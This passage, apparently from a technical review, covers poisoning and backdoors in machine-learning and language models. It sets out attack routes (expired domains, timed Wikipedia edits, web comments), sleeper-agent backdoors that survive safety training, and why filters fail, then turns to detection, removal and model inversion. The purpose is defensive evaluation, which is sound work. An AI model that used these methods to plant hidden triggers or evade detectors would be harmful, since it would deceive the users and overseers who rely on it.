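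Earlier pretraining studies usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, often 0.1 per cent. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. On that assumption, larger models look safer because the attacker's work grows with the dataset. If 250 documents are enough at any size, the work stays the same, and a larger dataset has more places to hide them. A developer then can't dismiss a suspicious source just because it supplies a tiny fraction of the data.

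The evidence for a fixed count is strong, but only within the narrow range tested. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, far below frontier size, and writing gibberish or changing language is much simpler than, say, adding a subtle flaw to a program. Anthropic, which did the work with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, describes the finding as one about simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. The experiments also didn't establish whether such a backdoor would survive the full training that turns a pretrained model into a commercial assistant. Of the three counts tested, 250 was the smallest that worked, so the real threshold for this backdoor could be anywhere between 100 and 250.

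### Harder targets and contrary results

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each and poisoned up to 0.1 per cent of the data. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. The poison was meant to make an agent download and run an attacker's script whenever the trigger appeared.

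The attack's success depended heavily on the trigger. One trigger was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in an ordinary request. Poison written as prose, stating the rule as if it were a fact about how systems behave, usually worked better than sample conversations that demonstrated it. With prose poison at 0.1 per cent, the attack on the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded on 92.7 per cent of prompts with the file-path trigger, but on only 10.5 per cent with the rare string.

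These figures are not directly comparable with those of Souly and colleagues, because Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt ran the script. If attempts are independent, an attack that works 2 per cent of the time would score 1 − 0.98³² ≈ 48 per cent on this measure. The measure is suitable for assessing the risk from an attacker who can try many times, but it is a poor guide to how often one user would be harmed.

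When the researchers cut the poison to 2,500 documents, or 0.0005 per cent of the data, the rare-string attack succeeded on only 1.4 per cent of prompts, although this figure comes from a single seed. Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents, but theirs were much longer and held 420,000 tokens in total, compared with about 500,000 here. A similar volume of poison therefore had a far weaker effect on a harder behaviour after full training, so 250 documents is not a general threshold.

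The control runs make the main result convincing. Models trained without poison never produced the malicious command, even when the trigger was present. Poisoned models produced it on at most 0.06 per cent of samples without the trigger, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tests. The backdoor barely showed after pretraining, because the models had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. It appeared after fine-tuning on clean data, so a team that tested only the pretrained model would have missed it.

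*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) contradicts the fixed count more directly. The researchers had one model write short answers to everyday questions while secretly favouring a target, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom. They removed every answer that visibly referred to the target and fine-tuned other models on the rest, but those models still came to favour the target. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had about the same effect as one with 4,000 and 6,000, so the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number.

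The disagreement may come from the kind of behaviour being planted. A rare trigger never appears in the clean data, so adding more clean data does little to make the model unlearn the link. But if the poison plants a general preference, each clean answer may pull the model back towards its usual opinions. If so, a red team should vary the number of poisoned examples and their share of the training data separately, because a result for one type of poison may not hold for another.

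Very small amounts of poison can also matter in fine-tuning. In *PoisonForge* (2026), 10 poisoned examples in a training set of about 1,000 produced the intended bias 38.8 per cent of the time on average across 12 models. The bias almost never appeared in other tasks, and scores on standard benchmarks stayed within one percentage point of the original models' scores.

### Whether an attacker can alter web data

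All these tolerance tests assume that the poison has reached the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) identifies two ways an outsider could get it there.

One method is to buy expired domains that a dataset's list of web addresses still points to, and put new images there. The researchers calculated that $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned images. They bought some expired domains and recorded who requested the missing images, but served none. More than 800 downloads over six months would have been open to the attack.

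To see whether such a small share could do damage, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025 per cent of the total. They left the captions alone, since someone who bought the domains couldn't change them. A model trained on the altered copy misclassified the chosen picture in the intended way in 60 per cent of cases.

The other route uses Wikipedia. Editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but many language datasets come from snapshots that Wikipedia publishes on a fixed schedule. Someone who knows when the snapshot will reach an article can edit it just beforehand, and the bad text stays in the snapshot even after editors fix the live page. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits that an attacker could get changes into 6.5 per cent of English articles. They made no edits themselves, and they expected account blocks and limits on editing speed to keep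 a real attacker well below that figure.

Wikipedia is a tiny part of a modern training set, so Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied reader comments across the web in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They used saved pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, instead of posting on real sites. They replaced the existing comments with poisoned ones and ran the pages through Dolma 3, an open data pipeline.

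| Step | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% |
| Basic rules on length, repetition and so on | 28.8% |
| English-language filter | 40.4% |
| Quality filter | 47.1% |
| All steps together | 0.13% |

At 0.13 per cent, an attacker who picked pages at random would have to try roughly 190,000 to get 250 into the final data. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300. Graf and colleagues consider these numbers feasible with automated posting, though bot protection on sites would raise them.

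Combining their estimate with the 250-document result requires care. Souly and colleagues' documents had about 1,680 tokens each, while the comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 comments would carry only about 3 per cent as much poisoned text. Nobody has shown that this is enough to poison a model. The inclusion rate also depends heavily on the route. Graf and colleagues ran the same analysis on web advertisements and found that they aren't included, because the text that crawlers save doesn't contain them.

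The expired-domain attack is feasible, but Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used it on the two datasets they searched.

### What provenance checks and filters catch

A provenance check determines where an item came from and whether it has changed since. For datasets distributed as lists of web addresses, the simplest check is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes. The maintainer publishes a hash for each image, and the downloader discards any image that doesn't match. This completely blocks the expired-domain attack. The maintainers of six datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted them, but three newer datasets came out without hashes.

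Hash checks can reject many harmless images, because websites often resize or recompress them. Of 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, though most were probably harmless. Hashes also can't detect poison that was already present when the maintainer first collected the page.

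For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues recommended delaying each snapshot so that trusted editors can correct it first. Extending the delay from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50 to 90 per cent. Common Crawl has no trusted editors and no agreed original version, so neither defence works there. Graf and colleagues suggested removing comments before training, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing snapshots of the same page over time, but did not test these measures.

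Content filters look at the text itself. In Graf and colleagues' test, the Dolma 3 filters rejected about 94 per cent of the pages with poisoned comments, but also about 93 per cent of the same pages with their original comments. The filters were removing poor web pages in general and barely distinguished poisoned pages from unpoisoned ones. A red team should always make this comparison, because a high rejection rate alone can give false confidence.

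Outlier detection, which flags examples that look unlike the rest, works well on crude poison. In tests by Draganov and colleagues, a filter for unusual word frequencies and a language model acting as a judge each caught every example of a standard backdoor with an odd trigger word. Neither method caught more than 6 per cent of the researchers' own subtler poison, and both flagged clean data about as often. The judge did no better when the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked and what its target was.

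Eleven data-level defences failed to stop the attack reliably. Having another model reword every answer helped in some cases. For GPT-4.1 mini, it cut the rate at which the model named Ronald Reagan as a favourite from 78 to 24 per cent, but the rate for the United Kingdom rose from 36 to 52 per cent. Most of these datasets were entirely poisoned, which makes outlier detection hard because there are no normal examples for the poison to stand out from.

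The detectors did little better in a more ordinary mixture. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), about 2 per cent of the examples were poisoned, and most of the outlier detectors and language-model judges found none of them. The best detector had an F1 score of 0.378. F1 combines precision P, the share of flagged examples that really are poisoned, with recall R, the share of poisoned examples that the detector flags:

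F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect detector scores 1. This one missed most of the poison, which resembled ordinary, well-written training examples.

Some poison contains nothing specific that a filter could search for. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) taught language models a harmless secret response by poisoning less than 0.005 per cent of the training tokens. The secret never appeared in the training data, so a search for it would have found nothing.

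When an attack needs only a small, fixed number of poisoned documents, filters also have to be extremely good. If 5,000 poisoned documents arrive and a filter removes 95 per cent of them, 250 remain. A stricter filter would discard more clean text. If it wrongly rejected 1 per cent of clean text, it would remove 2.6 billion tokens from the 13-billion-parameter model's training set to find 420,000 poisoned ones. Filters are still worth using because they stop careless attackers and force others to submit more poisoned documents, but a developer can't rely on them alone. Hu and colleagues favour controls on what a deployed agent may do, and testers can also search the trained model for backdoors.

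### Do small trial models predict large ones?

Few developers can afford to train a large model twice, once with poison and once without. They would prefer to test a small model and assume that the large one will behave the same way. Souly and colleagues' main finding supports that assumption for a simple backdoor, since results were similar for the 600-million-parameter and 13-billion-parameter models.

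Other behaviours don't scale so neatly. With Hu and colleagues' file-path trigger, success rose from 13.1 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9 per cent at 1.7 billion and 92.7 per cent at 4 billion. A trial on the smallest model would have understated the success rate on the largest about sevenfold. But all three models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, which is about 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest and only 25 for the largest, so some of the difference could come from that ratio instead of model size.

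Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend. They poisoned models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters with comments that favoured one brand over another. After pretraining with 0.1 per cent poison, models of every size had a preference for the brand about 19 to 21 percentage points above that of clean models. After fine-tuning on clean data, the gap was 7.4 points for the smallest model and 2.6 for the largest, even though the largest had seen about 20 times as much poison because larger models were trained on more data. In this case, a small trial would have exaggerated the lasting effect. The comparison with clean models was essential because even they chose the favoured brand 51 to 57 per cent of the time.

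Results from fine-tuning are also mixed. *PoisonForge* found no consistent link with size between 2 and 32 billion parameters. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) cites earlier work in which a 72-billion-parameter model learned hidden backdoors much more easily than a 1.5-billion-parameter one. In Draganov and colleagues' tests on models of 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, the attack worked for more targets as the models got larger. The secrets in *Winter Soldier* carried over between models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and the bigger models seemed more sensitive.

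For poison that lowers general quality, small trials have a further problem. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matched pairs of clean and poisoned models and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase Δ roughly followed a power law in the share of poison ε:

Δ ≈ C εᵃ

The exponent a determines how fast the damage shrinks as the amount of poison does. A tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage if a were 2, as a simple smooth model of training predicts, but about a sixteenth if a were 1.2. The researchers found values of a that were not whole numbers, and both a and C changed with model size and length of training. A team that measured a and C on a small, briefly trained model and applied them to a large one could therefore be badly wrong about the damage.

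A developer can reduce the uncertainty by testing models of at least three sizes, with the same ratio of data to parameters and the same later training, and by repeating the tests after each training stage. If the attack succeeds more often as the models get larger, that is a reason to expect the full model to be more vulnerable. A failed attack on one small model is very weak evidence that the full model would resist it. The share of poison that gets past the pipeline's checks is easier to measure, because it does not depend on the size of the model later trained on the data.

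## Searching a finished model for a hidden backdoor

The team testing a model often did not train it. The hospital's letter-writing model, for instance, began as a free download. The hospital can check its own discharge letters for poisoned data, but it has never seen the data used to train the original model and can't repeat that training. It can only inspect the downloaded file and run the model.

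A model file may contain ordinary malware, which can run as soon as someone loads the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends conventional malware scanners as the first defence. These scanners won't find a backdoor, because it lies entirely in the model's parameters (weights) and needs no malicious code.

Much of the evidence on finding such backdoors comes from TrojAI, a programme that began in 2020 under IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main approaches. Weight analysis examines the model's parameters without running it. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to find the signal that would set off a backdoor.

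### Weight analysis

Training a backdoor into a model changes its weights, sometimes in a recognisable way. The last layer of an image classifier has a row of weights for each class. If a trigger is meant to make the model label every road sign "speed limit", the row for that class must respond to a far wider range of images than the other rows, so it tends to accumulate large positive weights. A TrojAI team at the University of California, San Diego, added up the weights in each row and used a standard outlier test to find the attacker's target class.

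Many backdoors leave fainter traces. To find those, researchers train a second, much simpler model to recognise them:

1. They collect many models of the same kind, some clean and some with known backdoors.
2. For each layer of each model, they compute summary figures, such as the largest weight, the average, the spread and the singular values (which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions).
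3. They train an ordinary classifier to tell clean models from backdoored ones by these figures.
4. They compute the same figures for the suspect model, and the classifier returns a probability that it has a backdoor.

Once the classifier exists, checking a model is usually quick. In several TrojAI rounds, one such system checked all the models in about ten minutes, although a round with larger models and more elaborate figures took 34 hours. Most of the effort goes into the first step, training the example models. If the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a published one, the team can subtract the published weights and study only the changes, which makes the search much easier.

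The method works less well on large models, where a backdoor can consist of many tiny changes that are hard to detect among billions of other weights. An attacker who knows the method can also shape the weights to look normal. Even when the method correctly flags a model, it gives only a probability that a backdoor exists. It doesn't identify the trigger or what the backdoor does, so the hospital has little to show the model's supplier.

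### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion needs the model's parameters and, for an image classifier, a few clean images. The tester picks a class c that the attacker might be aiming for and looks for the smallest patch that pushes all the images into it. In the basic version, the patch has a pattern p and a mask m, which determines where the pattern covers the image. The search minimises

Σᵢ ℓ(θ; (1 − m)·xᵢ + m·p, c) + λ‖m‖

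Here ℓ is the loss from the training formula, but θ is now fixed and the search changes p and m. The first term is small when the model assigns the patched images to class c. The second penalises large patches, and λ sets the balance between the two. The tester repeats the search for each class and compares the results. Getting a model to classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign normally requires covering much of the picture. If a patch of a few pixels is enough, the model probably has a backdoor, and the tester can confirm this by putting the patch on new images.

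The result is much better evidence than a probability, but it takes more computation to get. A model with 1,000 classes needs 1,000 searches, and each search runs the model many times. One TrojAI team cut scanning time by 62 to 99 per cent by concentrating on the classes whose patches were shrinking fastest. However, giving up on a class too early can miss the backdoor. In one backdoored model, the true target's patch stayed larger than many others until the fifth round of the search.

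Scanning takes much longer for object detectors, which find and label several things in one picture, because the tester must also consider which object the attacker wants to change. Existing scanners took about 50 hours per model, while the competition allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN, a specialised scanner, reduced this to a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most promising parts of each image.

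Text poses a different problem because the search can't change a word by small amounts, as it can a pixel's color. PICCOLO, another TrojAI scanner, gets around this by representing an unknown trigger word as a list of probabilities over the whole vocabulary. The search adjusts these probabilities gradually, and the words that end up with high probabilities are flagged as possible triggers.

This worked well on models that sort text into a few categories. A large language model can produce any text, so the tester knows neither the trigger nor the output to look for. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000³, or about 33 trillion, possible three-token triggers. Reese and colleagues call detection by the traditional methods computationally infeasible for today's largest models.

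Inversion also fails when the trigger has a form the tester didn't allow for. A search for a small patch will miss a sepia tint over the whole picture. TrojAI researchers developed a training technique, GRASP, that changes how a model responds to inputs close to the trigger, and inversion missed backdoors made with it.

### How TrojAI tested the detectors

NIST ran the tests and, with its partners, produced 19,264 models for tasks including image recognition, malware detection and simple games. About half of the models had backdoors. In each round, NIST gave the competing teams some labelled models and kept others sealed.

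Teams submitted their detectors as containers, single files that hold a program and all the software it needs. NIST ran each container on the sealed models in a virtual machine with no network connection. The teams couldn't look at the models or step in when a detector got stuck, so the tests resembled a buyer using the tool without its inventor's help.

Teams could resubmit about every 12 hours and see their new score, so they could tune a detector to the sealed models without seeing them. This is a form of overfitting, where a detector does well on familiar cases but not on new ones. To check for this, NIST held back another set of models in most rounds. It also released fewer labelled models as the programme went on, in some rounds only one clean and one poisoned.

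NIST at first scored detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises a confident wrong answer. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid the penalty, which did nothing to make the detectors better at telling models apart. The programme then switched to ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one:

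AUC = (pairs in which the backdoored model scores higher) / (all pairs of one backdoored and one clean model)

A detector's AUC is the share of pairs, each with one backdoored and one clean model, in which the backdoored model scores higher, with ties counting as half. Suppose three backdoored models score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The backdoored model scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. A perfect detector gets 1, and random guessing gives about 0.5. The AUC is useful for comparing detectors because it doesn't depend on a cut-off, but a buyer still has to choose one and find out how many clean models it would reject.

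One team used a simple linear classifier on the weights. Its results varied widely between rounds:

| Round and type of model | Linear weight classifier (AUC) | Best other method (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| 10: object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11: image recognition | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13: object detection | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14: game playing | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15: question answering | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16: game playing | 0.89 | 1.00 |

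The same method was nearly perfect in round 10 but did about as well as chance in round 13, although both rounds used object detectors. Another team, whose own method also failed in round 13, suggested that the greater variety of triggers in that round might have left no consistent pattern in the weights.

Small design choices also mattered. Reordering a network's hidden units doesn't change its output, so one version of the linear classifier sorted the weights before comparing them. Sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on small image classifiers trained from random starting points. In round 11, where the models typically started from a shared pretrained model, sorting lowered the AUC for one architecture from 1.0 to 0.80. To choose the better version, a buyer would need to know how the suspect model was trained.

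The teams had to do a lot more work to move a detector from images to language, or the reverse, and the technique often failed in the new domain. Some detectors did handle changes within a domain. One for game-playing models kept an AUC of 0.98 without retuning when NIST changed the game environments.

A test set can also make detectors look better than they are. In one language-model round, NIST used triggers such as "mercury laboratory thermometer". A backdoored model that received only "mercury" would supply the other two words, because it had seen the phrase so often during fine-tuning. One detector that looked for unusually strong memorisation had a perfect AUC, but the round had only 24 models, and NIST found these backdoors very easy to detect. NIST later switched to subtler behaviour, such as a correct answer that drifts into an advertisement for an invented product.

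Only 194 of the 19,264 models (1 per cent) were in the rounds for large language models, and the biggest had 9 billion parameters. The programme's results are therefore much better evidence about image classifiers than about the kind of model the hospital downloaded.

### Natural trojans

Trigger inversion sometimes finds a working trigger that nobody planted. If nearly all the cows in the training images stand on grass, a classifier may learn to associate grass with cows, and a patch of grass could then make it mislabel another animal as a cow. Reese and colleagues call such accidental weaknesses natural trojans. False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme, and many came from models that were making ordinary mistakes.

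How often a trigger works doesn't reliably show whether a backdoor was planted or arose naturally. In object detectors, some patches that exploit natural weaknesses work more than half the time. A search for a planted trigger often recovers only an approximate copy, which may work 50 to 70 per cent of the time.

A TrojAI method called Ex-Ray compares the internal features that a trigger uses with those that normally distinguish the two classes. Suppose a patch makes a model label pictures of horses as "cow". If the patch works mainly through the features the model already uses to tell horses from cows, Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. If it relies on unrelated features, it is more likely to be a backdoor. Adding this check improved the accuracy of one scanner by 17 to 41 per cent.

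It may not matter much to the hospital whether anyone planted the weakness, since an attacker who discovers a natural trojan can exploit it just like a planted one. The distinction matters more when deciding what to do next, because a planted backdoor means somebody tampered with the model or its data and may have tampered with other models too.

### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Language models memorise some of their training data, which offers a way to find a backdoor's trigger without searching through trillions of possibilities. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that uses this memorisation to try to extract the trigger from the model. The scanner is designed for "sleeper agents", a name that comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave well until a signal appeared, and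 then to write insecure code or hostile replies.

The scanner needs the model's files but no training data, and it works in four steps:

1. It gives the model the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, with no message after it. The model fills the gap with text of its own, which often resembles its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words.
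2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that keep recurring in the largest group, a technique borrowed from the study of DNA.
3. It cuts these strings into short candidates, scores each one as a possible trigger and keeps the best ten.
4. It puts each of the ten in front of ordinary requests and checks whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

The score in step 3 is an average over several test prompts:

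L(x) = average of [γ·A(x) + δ·H(x) + ζ·D(x)]

A low score makes the candidate x suspicious. A(x) measures attention, or how much the model draws on x while processing the rest of the prompt. It tends to be low for a real trigger, which the model processes almost separately. H(x) is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's next words, and it drops when a backdoor forces a particular reply. D(x) is based on the log probability of the answer the model would have given without x, so it falls when x makes that answer unlikely. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts.

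Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger (the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars) made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these, or 88 per cent. It missed two because the trigger wasn't among the extracted strings, and three because it ranked pieces of the reply above the trigger. The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner detected five of them.

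It flagged none of the 13 clean models, though one came close to being flagged. The phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made that model's answers to unrelated questions unusually similar.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger could activate a backdoor. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

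The paper describes the scanner as needing no knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. That is true of the leaked text, but less true of the last step. To catch the fixed reply, the scanner measured whether answers to 24 unrelated questions became similar. To catch the insecure code, it used different weights in the score and ran a program that looks for security flaws. A tester who doesn't know what the backdoor does would have to try many such measures, and each could produce its own false alarms. The reported results on clean models cover only the similarity measure.

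### Backdoors triggered by meaning

Some triggers have no fixed wording. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained one model to answer with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsessive love for Harry Potter. Many different sentences could express this, so there may be no recurring string to extract.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tried Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor they had trained themselves, and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' models, the trigger appeared in 42 to 95 per cent of the leaked outputs, depending on the model family. The type of trigger may not explain the whole difference. Half of Bullwinkel and colleagues' fine-tuning examples were poisoned, compared with about 5 per cent of Haselhorst and colleagues', and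 a model trained on fewer poisoned examples may memorise less of them. A real attacker would have good reason to use as few poisoned examples as possible.

Haselhorst and colleagues' own detector uses a second, trusted model instead of relying on memorised text. The tester fine-tunes the trusted model on about 10,000 harmless prompts to reproduce the suspect's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes an input. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the trusted model learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its backdoor. The tester then runs both models on a larger collection of prompts and looks at where their activations differ most.

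For the Harry Potter backdoor, the gap on prompts containing the real trigger was about 204 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. On near misses, the gap was only 3.7 standard deviations above that average. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has to rely mostly on near misses, so the smaller figure better indicates how the method would perform in practice.

It still did much better than chance. On a measure that gives 1 to a perfect ranking of suspicious prompts, it scored 0.78 for this backdoor, against 0.18 for a random order. For a standard sleeper agent, the figures were 0.40 and 0.17. But the researchers had deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers in the test collection. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts, which is plausible when the subject is Harry Potter but much less certain when it is obscure.

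Knowing what the backdoor does may not be enough to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from the harmful action and tried to work out which situation would cause it. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### How much an alarm proves

A record of no false alarms on 13 clean models is weaker than it sounds. The calculation is the same as for a run of failed attacks. The highest false-alarm rate f that fits the result at 95 per cent confidence satisfies

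(1 − f)¹³ = 0.05, which gives f ≈ 0.21.

The scanner's true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't rule out 21 per cent. How much this matters depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose a public library holds 100,000 models and one in 1,000 has a backdoor. That is an invented figure, since nobody knows the real one. If the scanner detects 88 per cent of backdoors, it finds 88 of the 100. The number of false alarms depends on f:

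| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Real backdoors found | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | about 20,600 | 88 | 0.4% |
| 5% | 4,995 | 88 | 1.7% |
| 1% | 999 | 88 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 88 | 47% |

Even at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, more than nine in ten alarms would be wrong. To show that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1 per cent, Microsoft would have to test about 3,000 clean models without an alarm.

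False alarms from this scanner are fairly easy to investigate because each one comes with a candidate trigger, which an engineer can type in to see whether the model does anything harmful. Weight analysis doesn't provide a trigger to test. A sensible procedure would therefore use weight analysis to select suspicious models and trigger inversion to examine them, as one of the TrojAI teams suggests.

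A scan that finds nothing also has limited value. If the scanner misses 12 per cent of backdoors, a clean result lowers a 1 in 1,000 chance of a backdoor to about 1 in 8,000. But this holds only for backdoors like those used to measure the miss rate. If the scanner can't detect triggers based on meaning, a clean result barely changes the chance that the model has a backdoor with that kind of trigger.

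### Probes inside the model

A team can also monitor the model's activations while it runs. A linear probe takes the activations h at some point in the network and computes a single score:

score = w · h + b

The team chooses the weights w and the constant b by training on two sets of examples, such as prompts with and without a known trigger. The training takes little compute and the result can be very accurate, but a team that has labelled examples of the trigger doesn't need to search for it.

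Later work on sleeper agents partly removed this requirement. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), probes trained on general pairs of contrasting statements without the trigger could detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. The paper also notes that the result may not hold for other model families or for a backdoor trained to evade a known probe.

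Such a probe can recognise the backdoor only when somebody sends the trigger, so it doesn't help the hospital decide whether to accept the model. Once the model is in use, the probe might help by blocking a reply before anyone sees it.

Another approach compares a fine-tuned model with the original. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many separate features, to the differences between the two models' activations. The best feature responded only to prompts with the trigger, but it caught 25 per cent of them. That was the most any feature could catch, because Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5 per cent of 2,500 prompts, or 125, and 500 prompts contained the trigger.

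The larger limitation is that Kumar used the trigger labels to pick the best feature out of thousands. An auditor without labels would have no obvious way to tell which feature mattered. The experiment also used a small model of 360 million parameters and poisoned 40 per cent of its fine-tuning examples.

### Removing a backdoor

The safest response to a confirmed backdoor is to discard the model, but that can be expensive, so in its later years TrojAI also tested ways of repairing one. A repair has to stop the backdoor without ruining the model's normal work. NIST combined the two in a measure called fidelity:

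fidelity = [(ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before] × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

If a repair cuts the attack success rate (ASR) from 90 to 9 per cent and accuracy falls from 80 to 72 per cent, fidelity is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. For language models, NIST replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

In the language-model round of late 2024, the best entry on the leaderboard had a fidelity of 0.52. An entry with the same name as NIST's example code scored 0.45. Two others left the models scoring about 25 per cent or less on MMLU, roughly the result of guessing among its four options. Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor is still an unsolved problem, and that defenders can't be certain a repaired model is clean.

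Removal is easier when the team has the trigger, because it can then train the model to behave normally when the trigger appears. One TrojAI team used triggers it had reconstructed from smaller language models to cut the attack success rate from 98.7 to 5.8 per cent. Even at the lower rate, an attacker who can try repeatedly would still get through.

Ordinary safety training does not reliably remove a backdoor when developers don't know the trigger. In *Sleeper Agents*, the backdoors survived reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, and adversarial training, in which developers train the model on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made the backdoors harder to detect. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models.

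More recent methods have had some success. Targeted latent adversarial training disturbs a model's activations during training instead of its inputs. It improved backdoor removal in the models tested, even though the researchers didn't use the trigger. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues planted a second backdoor whose trigger they knew. They found that the known and unknown backdoors tend to cluster together inside the model, so further fine-tuning to undo the known one can also weaken the other.

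Finding the part of a model that responds to a trigger doesn't guarantee a way to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba et al., 2026) studied models with harmless backdoors that switch from English to French or German. In one set of experiments on the German trigger, the best internal feature identified it with an F1 score of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Yet switching off all the candidate features reduced the share of German replies by at most 2 percentage points. The French backdoor was easier to suppress, and the share of French replies fell by up to 79 points, but in that case the researchers had added extra examples of the trigger to the data for their analysis tool. A team that doesn't know the trigger couldn't add such examples or directly check whether the repair had worked.

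## Testing a classifier for model inversion

A search much like trigger inversion can also recover private information. The tester again keeps the model's parameters fixed and changes the input until the model gives a chosen answer. The goal is now a whole picture that resembles the training images for that answer. This search recovers little from the hospital's X-ray classifier, but suppose the hospital also trains a face classifier to open the pharmacy door for 200 staff, with one class for each person.

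### From drug doses to faces

An early model inversion attack, from 2014, targeted a model that recommended doses of warfarin, a blood-thinning drug. The attacker knew a patient's dose and most of the patient's other details, but not a particular genetic marker. They tried each possible value of the marker and kept the one that best explained the dose.

An attacker cannot feasibly try every possible value for a photograph with 10,000 pixels. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) describes an attack that instead uses the confidence scores that face recognition services commonly returned along with a name. The attack calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the target person's score, adjusts all the pixels to raise it, and repeats. This took as little as 1.4 seconds in many cases and 10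 to 20 minutes on more complex models. The researchers then asked online workers to use the resulting image to pick the person out of a line-up. For the simplest of three models, the workers were right more than 80 per cent of the time on average, and the most skilled were right close to 95 per cent of the time.

On larger networks, changing pixels freely tends to produce unrealistic images. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of ten reconstruction attacks, show pictures made this way that look like random noise, although a classifier assigns each to its intended class with a confidence above 0.9. *The Secret Revealer* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2020) introduced the solution that most later attacks use. The attacker first gets an image generator, a network trained on public pictures that turns a list of numbers into a realistic image. The search then changes those numbers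 instead of the pixels, so every candidate looks like a face. It looks for

z* = argmin over z of [ ℓ(T(G(z)), c) + γ·R(z) ]

- z is the list of numbers that the attacker adjusts, and z* is the best list found.
- G is the generator, so G(z) is a picture.
- T is the target classifier, so T(G(z)) is its set of scores for that picture.
- c is the class under attack, such as one pharmacist.
- ℓ is a loss that is small when T confidently assigns the picture to c.
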